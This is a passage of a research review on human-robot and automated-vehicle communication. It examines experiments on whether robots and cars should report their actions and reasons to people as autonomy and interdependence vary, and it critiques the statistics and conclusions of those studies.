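The effect of the robot's messages on situation awareness depended on interdependence, and this interaction was statistically significant. With low interdependence, people had clearly better situation awareness with any of the three communicating robots than with the silent one. Those working with the silent robot got 18% of the questions right, about what they would have got by guessing, since most questions had five possible answers. With high interdependence, people working with the silent robot got 56% right. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman suggest that people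 who depend on a robot watch it more closely, whatever it tells them.

With high interdependence, only the explaining robot significantly beat the silent one, by 71% to 56%. The explaining robot did not significantly beat the reporting robot, which scored 59%, so these results do not establish that people who depend on a robot need its reasons. The gap of 12 percentage points is about 2.4 times its standard error, which would be significant if it were the only comparison, but was not after the researchers corrected for comparing all the pairs.

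Plain reports raised situation awareness by 24 points with low interdependence but by only 3 points with high interdependence. Adding reasons to the reports raised it by a further 5 points with low interdependence and 12 points with high interdependence. The larger gain from reasons fits the task view, but much of the interaction comes from the falling value of plain reports, so the interaction alone does not show that reasons became more useful.

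The questions may also have favoured the explaining robot. With high interdependence, two of the eight questions were about which victims the robot could not carry and which it could not identify. The explaining robot stated these limitations in its messages, for example that it was "forbidden to carry critically injured adults". The adaptive robot stated each limitation the first time it came up, while users of the silent and reporting robots had to infer them from the requests for help. One extra correct answer out of eight adds 12.5 points, slightly more than the gap between the explaining and reporting robots. With low interdependence, different questions replaced these two, so the scores at the two levels are not strictly comparable.

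Repeating the reasons seems to have added little. The adaptive robot left out most of them after giving them once, and it still scored 69% with high interdependence, only 2 points below the explaining robot. Its lead over the silent robot was not statistically significant, but its small gap with the explaining robot gives no good reason to prefer constant explanation.

### Trust, reliance and workload with RescueBot

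People trusted all three communicating robots more than the silent one, but they did not trust the explaining robot more than the reporting robot. Trust was lower overall when interdependence was high. This may be due to the robot's new limitations, since people had to carry victims it could not lift. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman point out that trust might have changed differently if the human had needed help instead.

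People relied more on the explaining robot than on the silent one, and more on the adaptive robot than on the silent or reporting robots. Reliance on the explaining and reporting robots again did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that once people knew which victim the robot was going to fetch, they left it to do so.

Reliance on the robot fell when interdependence was high, but this is weak evidence of how willing people were to depend on it, because the rules of the task raised reliance when the work was divided and lowered it when the work was shared. In the divided task, the robot had four victims of its own to collect, including any that the participant found first. In the shared task, participants had to carry every critically injured adult themselves.

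High interdependence raised average workload from 34.5 to 39.4 points. The robot's messages did not significantly change workload, and users of the explaining robot reported slightly less of it than users of the reporting robot at both levels of interdependence. Short reasons did not seem to burden people in this task. The reasons were added to messages that people were already reading, whereas Hauptman and colleagues' participants also had a window of commands to follow.

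Knowing what the robot was doing mattered more to the team's success when interdependence was high. The researchers scored team performance by combining speed, accuracy and the number of victims rescued. Each additional percentage point of situation awareness was associated with 0.27 more points of team performance when interdependence was high, and 0.10 more when it was low. This is only a correlation, and more skilled players may both notice more and rescue more people. Still, it fits the idea that information is more useful to someone whose next move depends on the robot.

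However, greater interdependence does not necessarily require every kind of information. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman cite an experiment by Li, Sun and Miller on a task with joint actions, in which teams did better when the software agent shared only its goals than when it also shared what it knew about the surroundings. Someone lifting one end of a sofa mainly needs to know where the robot at the other end is heading, and may find a description of the whole room distracting.

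### How far low interdependence resembles high autonomy

RescueBot looks much like a highly autonomous robot when interdependence is low. It finds and delivers its own victims without help, and the participant has nothing to approve. When interdependence is high, it has to ask for help. It then does less of the task without human input, so its autonomy is also lower by the usual definition.

Read this way, the experiment helps explain why supporters of more explanation and supporters of less information disagree. A more independent robot can leave people knowing less about it while also giving them less need to know about it. People knew least about the silent robot when it worked separately, which is the gap that worries supporters of more explanation. But their knowledge of the robot also had the weakest link with the team's performance in that condition, as supporters of less information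 would expect.

RescueBot's partner had their own victims to rescue and did not have to supervise the robot. But the operator of an autonomous drone may have no task except to supervise it and stop it if it goes wrong. That operator needs to know about problems even though the drone can finish the job alone. Results from two teammates who work separately may therefore underestimate how much information a supervisor needs.

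A robot can also be both highly autonomous and highly interdependent. A robot carrying one end of a sofa might choose its own grip, speed and path, but it still needs a person at the other end, and that person needs to know when it is about to turn. Verhagen makes the general point that greater autonomy can let a machine either take on a distinct role in a closely linked team or work more independently. A less autonomous robot that must wait for consent, however, always depends on the person who gives it.

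Researchers can change how much a person and a robot depend on each other without changing how the robot makes decisions. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams* (2024), Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues divided 80 people among four kinds of team. In one kind, the person and the robot could each do everything alone, and in another, each had jobs that the other could not do. In a third, they could work faster by acting together, and in the fourth, they had to act together throughout. The robot followed the same rules in every team, so a single autonomy level would not have distinguished them. But people's trust tracked the accuracy of the robot's advice more closely in the teams that acted together.

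*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, likewise reports that teams with robots succeeded more by giving the person a meaningful role and fitting the robot's autonomy to the task than by making the robot as independent as possible. This suggests that designers should work out who depends on whom, and for what, before deciding what the robot should tell people.

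The results of the two main experiments somewhat favour the task view. Hauptman and colleagues varied whether the AI needed permission, kept the division of labour the same, and found no interaction between permission and explanation. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman varied the division of labour and found an interaction with explanation, but only for some measures. However, the Hauptman study had too few participants to detect a moderate interaction, and the Verhagen study changed the robot's abilities along with interdependence. Neither study varied autonomy and interdependence separately.

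The network exercise could be adapted to do this. Some participants would work on cables that the AI needed for its next step, and others on a separate part of the network. Within each group, the AI would either ask permission or act without asking, and would give either plain reports or reports of similar length that included reasons. If the task view is right, the value of the reasons should differ between the two groups but stay about the same whether or not the AI asks permission. The researchers would also have to introduce occasional mistakes and record whether participants caught them.

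## What older adults wanted from a robot at two autonomy levels

The experiments on permission and interdependence took place in simulators, but researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel had older adults work with real robots in a laboratory. In their table-laying experiment, they varied both the robot's autonomy level and whether it gave reasons, which let them test whether people want to know more or less as a robot does more on its own. But members of the group have drawn opposite conclusions from the experiment in different publications.

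The researchers were designing robots to help older people at home, and worried that a robot that did everything would leave its users bored, inactive and out of practice. They therefore counted participation as a benefit, even when it made the job slower. A warehouse robot's designer would probably consider the same extra effort a drawback.

### The table-setting experiment

Olatunji and colleagues recruited 14 people aged 62 to 82 and randomly assigned seven to low autonomy, in which the arm asked before each item, and seven to high autonomy, in which it worked alone. Everyone did the task twice, once with plain reports ("low transparency") and once with reasons added ("high transparency"), and the researchers varied the order. This use of "transparency" is narrower than usual.

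The participants were healthy, had no physical disability and came to the laboratory by themselves. Most said they liked learning to use new technology. People who need a robot to lay their table may be frailer and less interested in new technology.

The table gives the average times at each autonomy level, apparently in seconds, with both kinds of message combined. The last two columns give the p-values for the effect of autonomy and for its interaction with the kind of message.

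| Measure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Effect of autonomy | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total task time | 239.2 | 158.5 | 0.001 | not given |
| Robot's idle time | 156.2 | 88.9 | 0.004 | <0.001 |
| Person's active time | 31.1 | 1.7 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Delay before the person responded | 20.9 | 4.9 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Gaze on the robot | 175.6 | 135.7 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Gaze on the screen | 35.5 | 18.6 | 0.037 | 0.045 |

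The task took about 81 seconds less at high autonomy than at low. The arm was idle for 67 seconds less, so most of the time saved came from the arm not having to wait for people. People working with the autonomous arm were active for less than two seconds, about long enough to press a button.

Neither group seemed confused. People asked for clarification an average of 1.6 times at low autonomy and 0.7 times at high autonomy, which was not a significant difference. Their heart rates did not differ either. Those at low autonomy moved closer to the arm, which the researchers took as a sign of comfort, though they may also have done so because they were busier with the task.

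### How much of the time people watched the robot

People looked at the robot for longer at low autonomy, and the researchers treated this as a sign of engagement. But the task also took longer, so people had more time in which to look. Dividing the average gaze time by the average task time gives the share of the task that people spent watching the robot:

- At low autonomy, 175.6 / 239.2 is about 73%.
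- At high autonomy, 135.7 / 158.5 is about 86%.

People therefore watched the autonomous arm for less total time but for a larger share of the task. A researcher could report this as more or less engagement, depending on which measure they used.

These percentages are ratios of means, which can differ from the average of each person's percentage. If one person watches a robot for all of a 100-second task and another watches for 100 seconds of a 300-second task, the ratio of means is 200/400, or 50%, but the average of their two percentages is 67%. The published averages also can't be used to test whether the difference between 73% and 86% is statistically significant.

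The same calculation for the screen gives about 15% at low autonomy and 12% at high autonomy. But people at low autonomy also had to use the screen to choose items. If they looked at it for all 31 seconds of their active time, they had only about 4 seconds left just for reading messages, compared with about 17 seconds at high autonomy. This estimate is rough, since people could read a message while choosing an item, but it shows that looking at the screen longer doesn't necessarily mean being more interested in the messages.

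Assuming the time spent looking at the robot and the time spent looking at the screen didn't overlap, people at high autonomy looked elsewhere for only about 4 seconds, compared with 28 seconds at low autonomy. They had time to read explanations, but reading one meant looking away from a moving arm. They were also seeing the arm for the first time, and someone who has owned such a robot for a month may not watch it at all. Olatunji and colleagues call for longer studies because familiarity may change how much information people want.

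### Problems with the interaction effects

Olatunji and colleagues concluded that the combination of autonomy level and message mattered more than the message alone. They based this largely on the significant interactions, but the one for the robot's idle time cannot be right as reported. The published test has four degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons it makes), but it should have one, because a two-by-two experiment has only one difference of differences.

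The idle-time result also conflicts with the researchers' other figures. The autonomous arm followed nearly the same schedule in every run, and its idle time had a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds, compared with 70 seconds at low autonomy. Adding reasons therefore cannot have changed the autonomous arm's average idle time by more than about 5 seconds. Any large effect must have come at low autonomy, where people could keep the arm waiting while they read.

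In that case, the average effect of adding reasons and the interaction both depend on the same difference at low autonomy, so they should be about equally significant. But the researchers report a highly significant interaction and no significant average effect.

The interaction effect on people's active time has a different problem. People using the autonomous arm had almost nothing to do except press a button, so the messages could hardly change how active they were. The effect therefore cannot show what people wanted to know at high autonomy, and may show only that giving reasons changed how long people at low autonomy took to choose.

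The gaze results are more useful because people at both autonomy levels could look where they liked. They suggest that adding reasons changed people's attention differently at the two levels, but the result for the screen is borderline. The test used 24 degrees of freedom for estimating chance variation, as if the 28 runs had come from 28 different people. With 14 people in two groups, it should have used 12, which would give a p-value of about 0.056 for the same test statistic.

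The paper's text gives average gaze times for each autonomy level, but not for each level with and without reasons. The reported p-values therefore don't show whether reasons increased the time people spent looking at the screen more at high autonomy or at low autonomy.

*Levels of automation in a robot assistant for elder care* (Gutman, 2021), a master's thesis by a member of the group, reprints the experiment with the same averages and adds some test statistics. It gives a p-value of 0.033 for the overall comparison of the four conditions, but the accompanying statistic corresponds to about 0.10. The evidence that the four conditions differed overall may therefore be weaker than reported, although autonomy clearly changed how long the task took and how much people did.

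### Two opposite accounts of what people preferred

Olatunji and colleagues write that people seemed to want more information when the robot was more autonomous. They attribute this to people having less attention to spare for messages when they are busy with the robot. They also write that people seemed to prefer less information "when they were more active with the robot (high LOA)", where LOA means level of automation. People were more active at low autonomy, so "high" appears to be a mistake for "low", but the passage is otherwise consistent.

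In the reprinted discussion, Gutman reports the reverse: people seem to prefer less information when the robot is more autonomous and more when they are more involved. The participants and averages are the same, and Gutman does not explain the change.

Both accounts rely on Alan Baddeley's model of how people briefly hold visual and spatial information in mind. Olatunji and colleagues use it to explain why busy people want less information, while Gutman uses it to explain why they can still handle more, arguing that reading a display is passive. Because the model can explain both results, it gives no reason to believe either one.

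The abstracts also conflict. In the 2021 abstract by Olatunji and colleagues, people at low autonomy participated more when they received less information, but in the abstract of the conference version, *Improving the Interaction of Older Adults* (2019), they participated more when they received more information. The 2021 version may be an earlier draft, so the dates don't show that the group changed its mind.

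The group's later advice follows Gutman's account. Olatunji's summary of doctoral research, *Socially Assistive Robots in Eldercare*, recommends pairing low autonomy with high transparency to keep older adults informed, and high autonomy with low transparency to avoid overloading them. *Levels of Automation and Transparency* (2021), a journal article covering both table setting and a robot that follows its user, reports that low autonomy with high transparency encouraged older adults to engage in the activity while giving them adequate information.

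### Which account the data support

The table-setting data do not establish either preference. Olatunji and colleagues based their claim on what they observed during the sessions, and report no rating or count of how much information people wanted. They could have asked, because everyone tried both kinds of message and then filled in a questionnaire comparing the two sessions.

Even a vote would have needed a lopsided result to be convincing. For example, five of the seven people at high autonomy might have preferred messages with reasons, compared with two of the seven at low autonomy. If seven of the 14 people preferred reasons regardless of autonomy, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time. A split of six to one would arise about 3% of the time.

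The finding about participation doesn't settle the question either. The conference abstract compares low autonomy plus more information with high autonomy plus less information, so both factors change at once. Averaged over both kinds of message, people were active for 31 seconds at low autonomy and 2 seconds at high autonomy, so almost any low-autonomy condition would involve people more than any high-autonomy condition, whatever the messages said. To test whether reasons encourage participation, the researchers would have to compare the two kinds of message at the same autonomy level.

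The advice to tell people less at high autonomy comes from a concern about overload, but Olatunji and colleagues report no measure of workload for the table-setting task. Participants at high autonomy had little to do except watch, so they seem less likely to have been overloaded than those who had to choose each item. The advice may still suit someone who has other things to do, or who finds it tiring to look back and forth between an arm and a screen.

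The only reason the researchers quote, that the user asked for the plate, is also a poor test. At low autonomy users already know they asked for the plate, and at high autonomy they asked only for the arm to start, so this reason would not explain why the plate came next. A better test would use a reason people could not already guess, such as "I am bringing the plate first because the fork goes beside it."

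The group's recommendations are therefore best treated as two hypotheses. Users of the autonomous robot may have wanted more information because they had time to read it, or less because they had little to decide. The experiment does not show which reason mattered more to them.

### What people wanted to hear from a robot behind them

The group asked about preferences more directly in *User-Centered Feedback Design in Person-following Robots for Older Adults* (Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2021). A wheeled robot followed people along a 40-metre corridor to fetch an item. It tracked the person with a camera and kept its distance without any steering from them. The paper reports 35 participants, but its stages had 13, 12 and 20, so some people apparently took part in more than one.

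In the stage about message content, 13 people aged 65 to 85 tried three kinds of spoken message in random order. The robot told them what it was doing, such as "following"; why, such as stopping because of an obstacle; or what it would do next, such as stopping whenever they stopped. All 13 wanted to know what it was doing. Only five (38%) also wanted to know why, and three (23%) wanted to know what it would do next.

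These results are a better guide to preference than the observations from table setting, because the researchers asked people what they wanted. But with 13 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who want reasons runs from about 18% to 64%, so most older adults might want reasons from such a robot even though most of this sample did not.

The robot's messages were in English at this stage, and 85% of the participants wanted it to speak their own language, Hebrew. The foreign language may have made longer messages less appealing. The researchers let people choose the language in later stages, but did not repeat the comparison between status reports and reasons.

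Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues suggest that people preferred basic status reports because they trusted the robot to look after itself. Overload doesn't seem to explain the preference, as people reported no discomfort or excess workload with the fuller messages. The robot's reasons for its actions may also have been too obvious to need explaining. Someone who has just stopped walking knows why the robot behind them has stopped, but may want to hear about an obstacle they can't see. Asking people about reasons in general wouldn't reveal that difference.

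Age may matter as well. The researchers contrast their results with an experiment by Sanders and colleagues in which people aged 18 to 22 preferred fuller information. The robot in that experiment was simulated on a computer, though, so the difference could come from the participants' age, the lack of a physical robot to watch, or the task.

The researchers then tested how and when the robot should speak. Ten of 12 people preferred a voice to beeps. Ten also preferred updates every few seconds to messages only at the start and end, and most of those chose an interval of five seconds over ten. They said it helped them know what the robot was doing behind them. (Some of the percentages in the paper fit 13 people better than 12, but the preference is large either way.)

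These users wanted only one kind of information, but they wanted it often. In the final stage, people who heard the robot's updates took an average of 77 seconds to pick up the item, so at one update every five seconds the robot would have spoken about 15 times. A designer could have followed the advice to give "less information" and still respected these users' wishes by leaving out the reasons, but not by making the updates rarer.

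Olatunji, Oron-Gilad and colleagues speculate that people may need less frequent updates from a more autonomous robot than from one that depends on them for each action. They couldn't test this because they didn't vary autonomy in these studies. The robot followed people without their help, and people still wanted constant updates, probably because it was out of sight. Someone sitting in front of a table-laying arm can see that it is still working, so they may not need to hear "bringing the plate" again five seconds later.

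The final stage compared ten people who heard the updates with ten who worked with a silent robot. People who heard the updates rated their understanding at 2.76 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.83 for the others. They also finished picking up the item in 77 seconds rather than 123. The researchers took this as a sign that people trusted the robot enough to concentrate on the task. The comparison is good evidence for telling people what a robot is doing when they can't see it, but none of the robots gave reasons.

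### Clearing the table

The table-setting participants also recommended a voice. Gutman reports that many disliked having to follow the arm's messages by eye, and this led the group to compare different ways of presenting the same kind of information. For the next experiment, Gutman describes 22 people aged 70 or over who worked with the same arm as it cleared plates and cutlery from a table. (The thesis elsewhere gives the number as 21.)

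Everyone tried three autonomy levels. At the lowest, they chose each item for the arm to remove. At the middle level, the arm suggested an item and waited for approval, and at the highest, it cleared everything once they started it. Each person received one type of feedback throughout: text on a screen, a green light on the arm or a recorded voice. The text and the voice reported what the arm was doing, but none of the feedback explained why.

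Eleven people preferred the highest autonomy level, seven the middle and four the lowest, so half the participants preferred to keep some say in what the arm did. This even split is hard to reconcile with Gutman's general conclusion that older adults lean towards being involved in controlling the task. Gutman also states that most people in the table-setting experiment preferred high autonomy, but each of them had tried only one level and so could not compare the two.

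The order in which people tried the levels affected their satisfaction. Some who had chosen the items themselves felt that the arm took control away from them when it became more autonomous. One asked, "Why is he not listening to me this time?" This person needed to know that the arm would now choose the items. Hearing "taking the plate" or a reason for taking it would not have explained that, so a single announcement when the autonomy level changed might have been more useful.

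People rarely looked at the screen and said they preferred the voice. How much they gestured at the arm varied with the combination of autonomy and feedback (p = 0.017). The type of feedback made the most difference at high autonomy, where the voice stood out. Gutman interprets the gestures as involvement, and argues that feedback matters more at high autonomy because it keeps the person involved in the task. The gestures could also mean that people were confused by the arm or trying to get its attention.

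*Evaluating levels of automation with different feedback modes* (2023), a later article on the table-clearing robot, reports an experiment with 27 older adults, three autonomy levels and two types of feedback. The overall interaction was better with high autonomy and voice feedback than with the other combinations. This counts against a simple rule that a robot should communicate less as it becomes more autonomous. The result is still compatible with a robot leaving out the reasons for its actions, because the experiment varied how the robot communicated, not whether it explained itself.

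Spoken messages have a practical advantage for an autonomous arm because people can keep watching it while they listen. In the table-setting experiment, participants watched the arm for about 86% of the task at high autonomy, so messages on a separate screen competed with it for their attention. If the experiment had used a voice, reasons might have seemed less distracting, and the recommendation to avoid them at high autonomy might have been different.

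The comparison with the light is harder to interpret because a voice and a light can differ in how much information they give, as well as in its form. A green light shows that the arm is doing something, while a voice can say that it is taking the fork. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing a voice with a screen that uses exactly the same words.

### When the person has something else to do

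Participants in the table-setting and table-clearing experiments had nothing else to do while the robot worked. At home, people might start the robot so they can cook or talk to a guest. Gutman planned to study older adults doing two tasks at once but could not recruit them because of the Covid-19 pandemic. The study instead used 80 students, with an average age of 26, as stand-ins for caregivers.

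The students assembled patterns from coloured cubes that a small robot arm brought them. At low autonomy, they chose each cube on a screen. At high autonomy, they only asked for the next one, and the arm brought cubes in an order the researchers had programmed. Everyone tried both levels. Half the students also had to play Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides toy cars to free one from a traffic jam. For half the students, the cubes also had numbers that had to match the pattern, which made the assembly harder.

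Of the 40 students who had the puzzle, 32 preferred high autonomy. Gutman reports that 59% of all the students preferred low autonomy, but the counts by order show that 47 of the 80 (59%) preferred high autonomy, so the text appears to have swapped the labels. By subtraction, 15 of the 40 students without the puzzle preferred high autonomy.

A second task raised the share who preferred high autonomy from about 38% to 80%. The difference of 42.5 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 23 to 62 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. This is much clearer evidence about preference than anything from the table-setting experiment, but it comes from students and concerns how much the robot should do rather than how much it should tell them.

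Harder assembly, by contrast, seemed to make students less likely to prefer high autonomy. Of the 40 students whose cubes had numbers, 17 preferred it, compared with 30 of the 40 with plain cubes. Gutman suggests that people want more control when a task is complex because they expect to handle problems better than the robot. But numbering the cubes had little effect on most other measures, and Gutman acknowledges that the two versions may not have differed enough in difficulty.

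Students with a second task preferred high autonomy, which fits Miller's argument that people delegate to free their attention. Gutman nonetheless recommends that users always know what the robot is doing, at every autonomy level. Short status reports could keep users informed while leaving their attention free, but the students' experiment did not compare different messages.

Gutman expects that older adults would also prefer high autonomy when they have more to do, but thinks testing this would require a less demanding second task. Such a study could also settle what the table-setting experiment left open by having older adults set a table with the arm at each autonomy level, with and without the second task, and asking them after each round whether they wanted the arm to give its reasons.

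## What people want to know as a car takes over the driving

A car may be able to drive itself on the motorway but need constant supervision in town, so the same person can be a driver, a supervisor and a passenger in one trip. This makes automated driving a useful second test of whether people need to know more or less as a machine does more on its own. Researchers have also measured both what information people like to get and how well they drive or take over, and the information people like isn't always what helps them perform best.

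Engineers usually describe a car's autonomy with the levels of SAE International, a standards organisation. Naujoks, Hergeth and colleagues (2020), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Human-Machine Interfaces of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three of them by what is left for the person to do:

- At Level 2, the person monitors the road and must be ready to intervene.
- At Level 3, the person only has to take over when the car reaches its limits or malfunctions.
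- At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within the conditions it was designed for.

If people need information mainly to carry out these duties, a Level 2 supervisor should need the most from the car and a Level 4 passenger the least. A person driving an ordinary car needs little from it, so the need would rise and then fall as autonomy increases. The same might be true of robots that ask for consent only at middle levels of autonomy.

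Some researchers expect the need for explanation to keep rising. Rakotonirainy and colleagues (2026) argue that cars become harder to understand as they become more capable, and propose explanations that adapt to the user's expertise and the urgency of the situation. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish that more explanation would make passengers safer or happier.

### Announcing an emergency stop

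In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) ran a two-by-two experiment that varied whether drivers were told what the car was doing and whether they were told why. Sixty-four students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre course in a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. They drove the car themselves, but it braked automatically when an obstacle such as debris or a jaywalker appeared in the road.

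A quarter of the students heard "Car is braking" just before the car braked, a quarter heard "Obstacle ahead", and a quarter heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead". The rest heard no message. (The researchers call the first message "how" information, but it is what-information in the usual sense.)

The students who heard only that the car was braking drove worst. They went over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. With 16 people in each group, a difference this large would arise by chance about 0.1% of the time.

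However, the messages had a significant effect on only one of six driving measures, road-edge excursions. The others were collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic-light violations and driving time. Even if the messages affected none of the six measures, and the measures were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least one significant result. The interaction between the two kinds of information has a p-value of about 0.011, which rises to about 0.065 after a simple correction for six tests.

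Giving the reason alone also made no difference to road-edge excursions compared with silence. Adding a reason to "Car is braking" seems to have prevented a problem that the bare message caused, but this doesn't show that reasons make people drive better in general. Koo and colleagues suggest that the bare message made drivers passive, as if the car were now responsible, or left them wondering why it was braking, but they did not test either explanation.

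The message "Obstacle ahead" both explains why the car is braking and warns the driver about the road. A driver can use the warning to steer without caring why the car braked. An experimenter could separate the two effects by comparing this message with one that gives a reason but no information about the road, such as "Car is braking because the safety system is on."

### Did drivers dislike the fuller message?

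Koo and colleagues report that people felt best after hearing the reason alone and worst after hearing both the action and the reason. They conclude that the fuller message made drivers anxious, probably by giving them too much to process in an emergency. Designers would then have to choose between giving the reason alone, which people prefer, and giving the fuller message, which helps them stay on the road.

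This conflict is less well supported than the driving result. Participants rated how well "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated" described their feelings, and the researchers combined the three ratings into one score. A high score could therefore reflect annoyance at a long message rather than anxiety.

It is also uncertain whether a higher score means better or worse feelings. Koo and colleagues write that they reversed the scale so that higher meant better. But the fuller message, which they say people liked least, scored 15.57, and the best-liked condition scored 11.75. They probably reported the scores without reversing them. If they did reverse them, people liked the fuller message best and there is no conflict.

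The published test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.02 for the interaction, not the reported "p < 0.001", whichever way the scale runs. Assuming 16 people in each group, a direct comparison of the two scores gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

People who heard a reason, with or without the action, gave the car a higher score for "machine acceptance", which combines ratings for "intelligent", "helpful", "dominant" and "reliable". They averaged 24.3, compared with 21.4 for the others. These scores also appear to be sums of ten-point ratings, so the difference is about 0.7 points per adjective.

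The experiment supports telling people who are still driving why the car is acting as well as what it is doing. It can't show whether the reason becomes more or less valuable as autonomy rises, because the car had the same autonomy in every condition. Koo and colleagues recommend giving only the reason in situations that are not critical to safety, but they tested the messages only in emergencies.

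### What people want when they are only riding

In an interview study published in 2025, 17 licensed US drivers watched three short videos filmed from inside an automated car. Five heard only what the car was doing, such as "Rerouting", and five heard only why, such as "Severe accident ahead". Another five heard both, and the other two heard neither.

All five people who heard both described the experience positively, saying the messages helped them understand what the car had detected and how it would respond. But three of them also said they felt overwhelmed when sounds and images arrived together in demanding situations such as dense city traffic. Some expected to want less explanation once they were used to the car.

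Four of the five people who heard only the action said they had to make an effort to interpret it. Three of the five who heard only the reason said the same, since an accident ahead could lead a car to stop, slow down or turn off. The two who heard nothing were confused and anxious, and one compared the ride to being kidnapped.

The researchers concluded that the combination worked best. But each participant heard only one of the four versions, so none of them could compare the versions. Each group also had five people or fewer, so a few talkative or nervous participants could have changed the ranking.

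These passengers liked the kind of message that Koo and colleagues' drivers apparently disliked. People watching a video have nothing to steer, so they may have more attention for a full sentence. This would support giving people more explanation as they do less. The messages also differed in how much stating the action added to the reason. People can already guess from "Obstacle ahead" that the car will brake, but they can't tell from "Severe accident ahead" that it will take another route.

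Timing may matter as well as content. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan said that explanations promoted trust only if people received them before the car acted (quoted in DBusiness, *Report Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing*). A passenger who hears about a detour afterwards may have spent several minutes wondering whether the car was lost.

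### When the passenger has something else to do

Passengers in a highly automated car may want to read or work, which could reduce how much information they want from it. For *Information Needs and Visual Attention during Urban, Highly Automated Driving*, Feierle, Danner and colleagues (2020) tested this by having 40 people ride through a simulated city in a car they never had to take over. Half of them had another activity to do. The car turned at junctions, followed other vehicles, and passed roadworks and a broken-down vehicle.

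The table gives the share of time that people looked at the windscreen and at the instrument cluster, the display behind the steering wheel.

| | With another activity | Without another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 31.8% | 76.3% |
| Instrument cluster | 5.6% | 7.1% |

The activity reduced the share of time people spent looking at the road by 44.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 35 to 54 points. The share spent looking at the car's instruments changed by only 1.5 points, which could easily be due to chance. Users of the table-laying arm might likewise watch it much less at home than they did in the laboratory.

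Having another activity had no significant effect on how much information people said they needed. Feierle and colleagues reported higher median ratings for system status among people with another activity (5.25 compared with 4.00), and lower ones for navigation, current speed and the speed limit. This would make sense if busy passengers mainly wanted to know that the car was still working. But the sample was small, and none of these differences is reliable enough to base a design on.

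Participants also asked for information that the display didn't show, including the car's manoeuvres and the reasons for them. They didn't have to supervise the car, so they didn't need these reasons to stay safe. This suggests that people remain interested in a machine's reasons even when it can do the whole job. It doesn't show that their interest grows with autonomy, because all 40 participants rode at the same autonomy level.

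In *What would drivers like to know during automated driving?*, Beggiato, Hartwich and colleagues (2015) examined information needs at different levels of automation. Later researchers group their work with exploratory, qualitative studies of drivers' preferences. Such studies are good for finding out what information drivers think to ask for, but they can't establish whether that information would help a driver notice a fault or take over in time.

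People also want quite different amounts of information at the same autonomy level. *In the passenger seat* (2020) divided participants by how much they trusted automated driving before they tried it, and the 26 with lower trust reported needing more information during the ride than the 24 with higher trust. A report from VDA, Germany's car-industry association, says older people are afraid of being at the mercy of an automated car and therefore want to monitor it. It adds that the information to display depends strongly on the situation.

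People probably want some of this information for reassurance. A nervous passenger may want to hear that the car has detected a cyclist even though they would do nothing differently. That is a good reason to offer the message in a passenger car, but they may stop wanting it after a month of uneventful trips.

The opposite problem arises at Level 2, or partial automation. In one set of interviews, some drivers did not want detailed information about the car, although they would need it to supervise the car safely. If these drivers could turn off everything they disliked, they would find the display more pleasant but supervise the car less well.

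### What helps people take over

At Level 3, a good test of a display is whether people take over quickly and safely, since they may have to do so after minutes of reading or watching a film. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) reports a simulator experiment in which 64 people made planned and unplanned takeovers from a Level 3 car, some with a basic display and some with an explanatory one. The explanatory display did not significantly reduce takeover time.

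An explanation could still help people take over better, even if they don't take over sooner. A driver who knows that the lane ahead is closed may spend an extra half-second checking the mirror and then change lanes more safely. The explanation would look useless or even harmful if it were judged by takeover time alone.

People also have to take over when the car fails without asking them to. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) examines these silent failures in a simulator, using displays meant to help drivers anticipate what will happen next. The researchers' models suggest that the displays affected takeovers indirectly, by improving drivers' situation awareness. The researchers present this explanation as an initial one, but it fits the argument that someone who may have to take over mainly needs to know what is happening and what comes next.

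McManus and Chen came closer to testing whether the best message depends on autonomy. They had 72 people either drive manually or ride in an automated car until a simulated hacking attack sent their car towards another vehicle. Just before the attack, half of each group heard a tone and half heard "Danger, hacking attempt incoming". The drivers then had five seconds to prevent a crash.

Neither the automation nor the type of warning significantly affected how many people responded successfully or how close they came to a collision. People who had been driving manually steered more gently than those who had been using the automation. Those who heard the spoken warning tended to steer more sharply, but this effect fell just short of significance. The abstract mentions no interaction between automation and warning, so the experiment doesn't show that drivers using automation need a different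 message.

The spoken warning gave a cause that drivers could do little about. It did not tell them to hold the wheel or warn them which way the car would swerve. A message such as "Steer left" might have been more useful, and an experiment with it would test whether drivers in an emergency benefit more from instructions than from explanations.

More recent experiments have mostly varied explanations without varying autonomy. For example, *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (Jin, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested rational explanations, emotional explanations and no explanation on 270 online participants. The experiment varied whether the car was following another vehicle, changing lanes or braking hard, but not how much of the driving it did.

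### Liking a display and benefiting from it

Several experiments with more automated cars show why designers should measure preference and benefit separately. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) compared explanations that helped people perceive a situation, comprehend it or predict what would happen next. People reported the highest trust with the comprehension explanations, which are closest to why-information, but they also reported higher mental workload with them.

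A longer message does not always demand more of people. Naujoks, Forster and colleagues (2017), as summarised alongside Feierle and colleagues, gave 17 people another task to do in a Level 3 simulator. When the car announced its coming manoeuvres in speech instead of only making a sound, people reported less visual workload, checked the display less and clearly preferred the speech. They benefited even though the car did not explain why it was making each manoeuvre.

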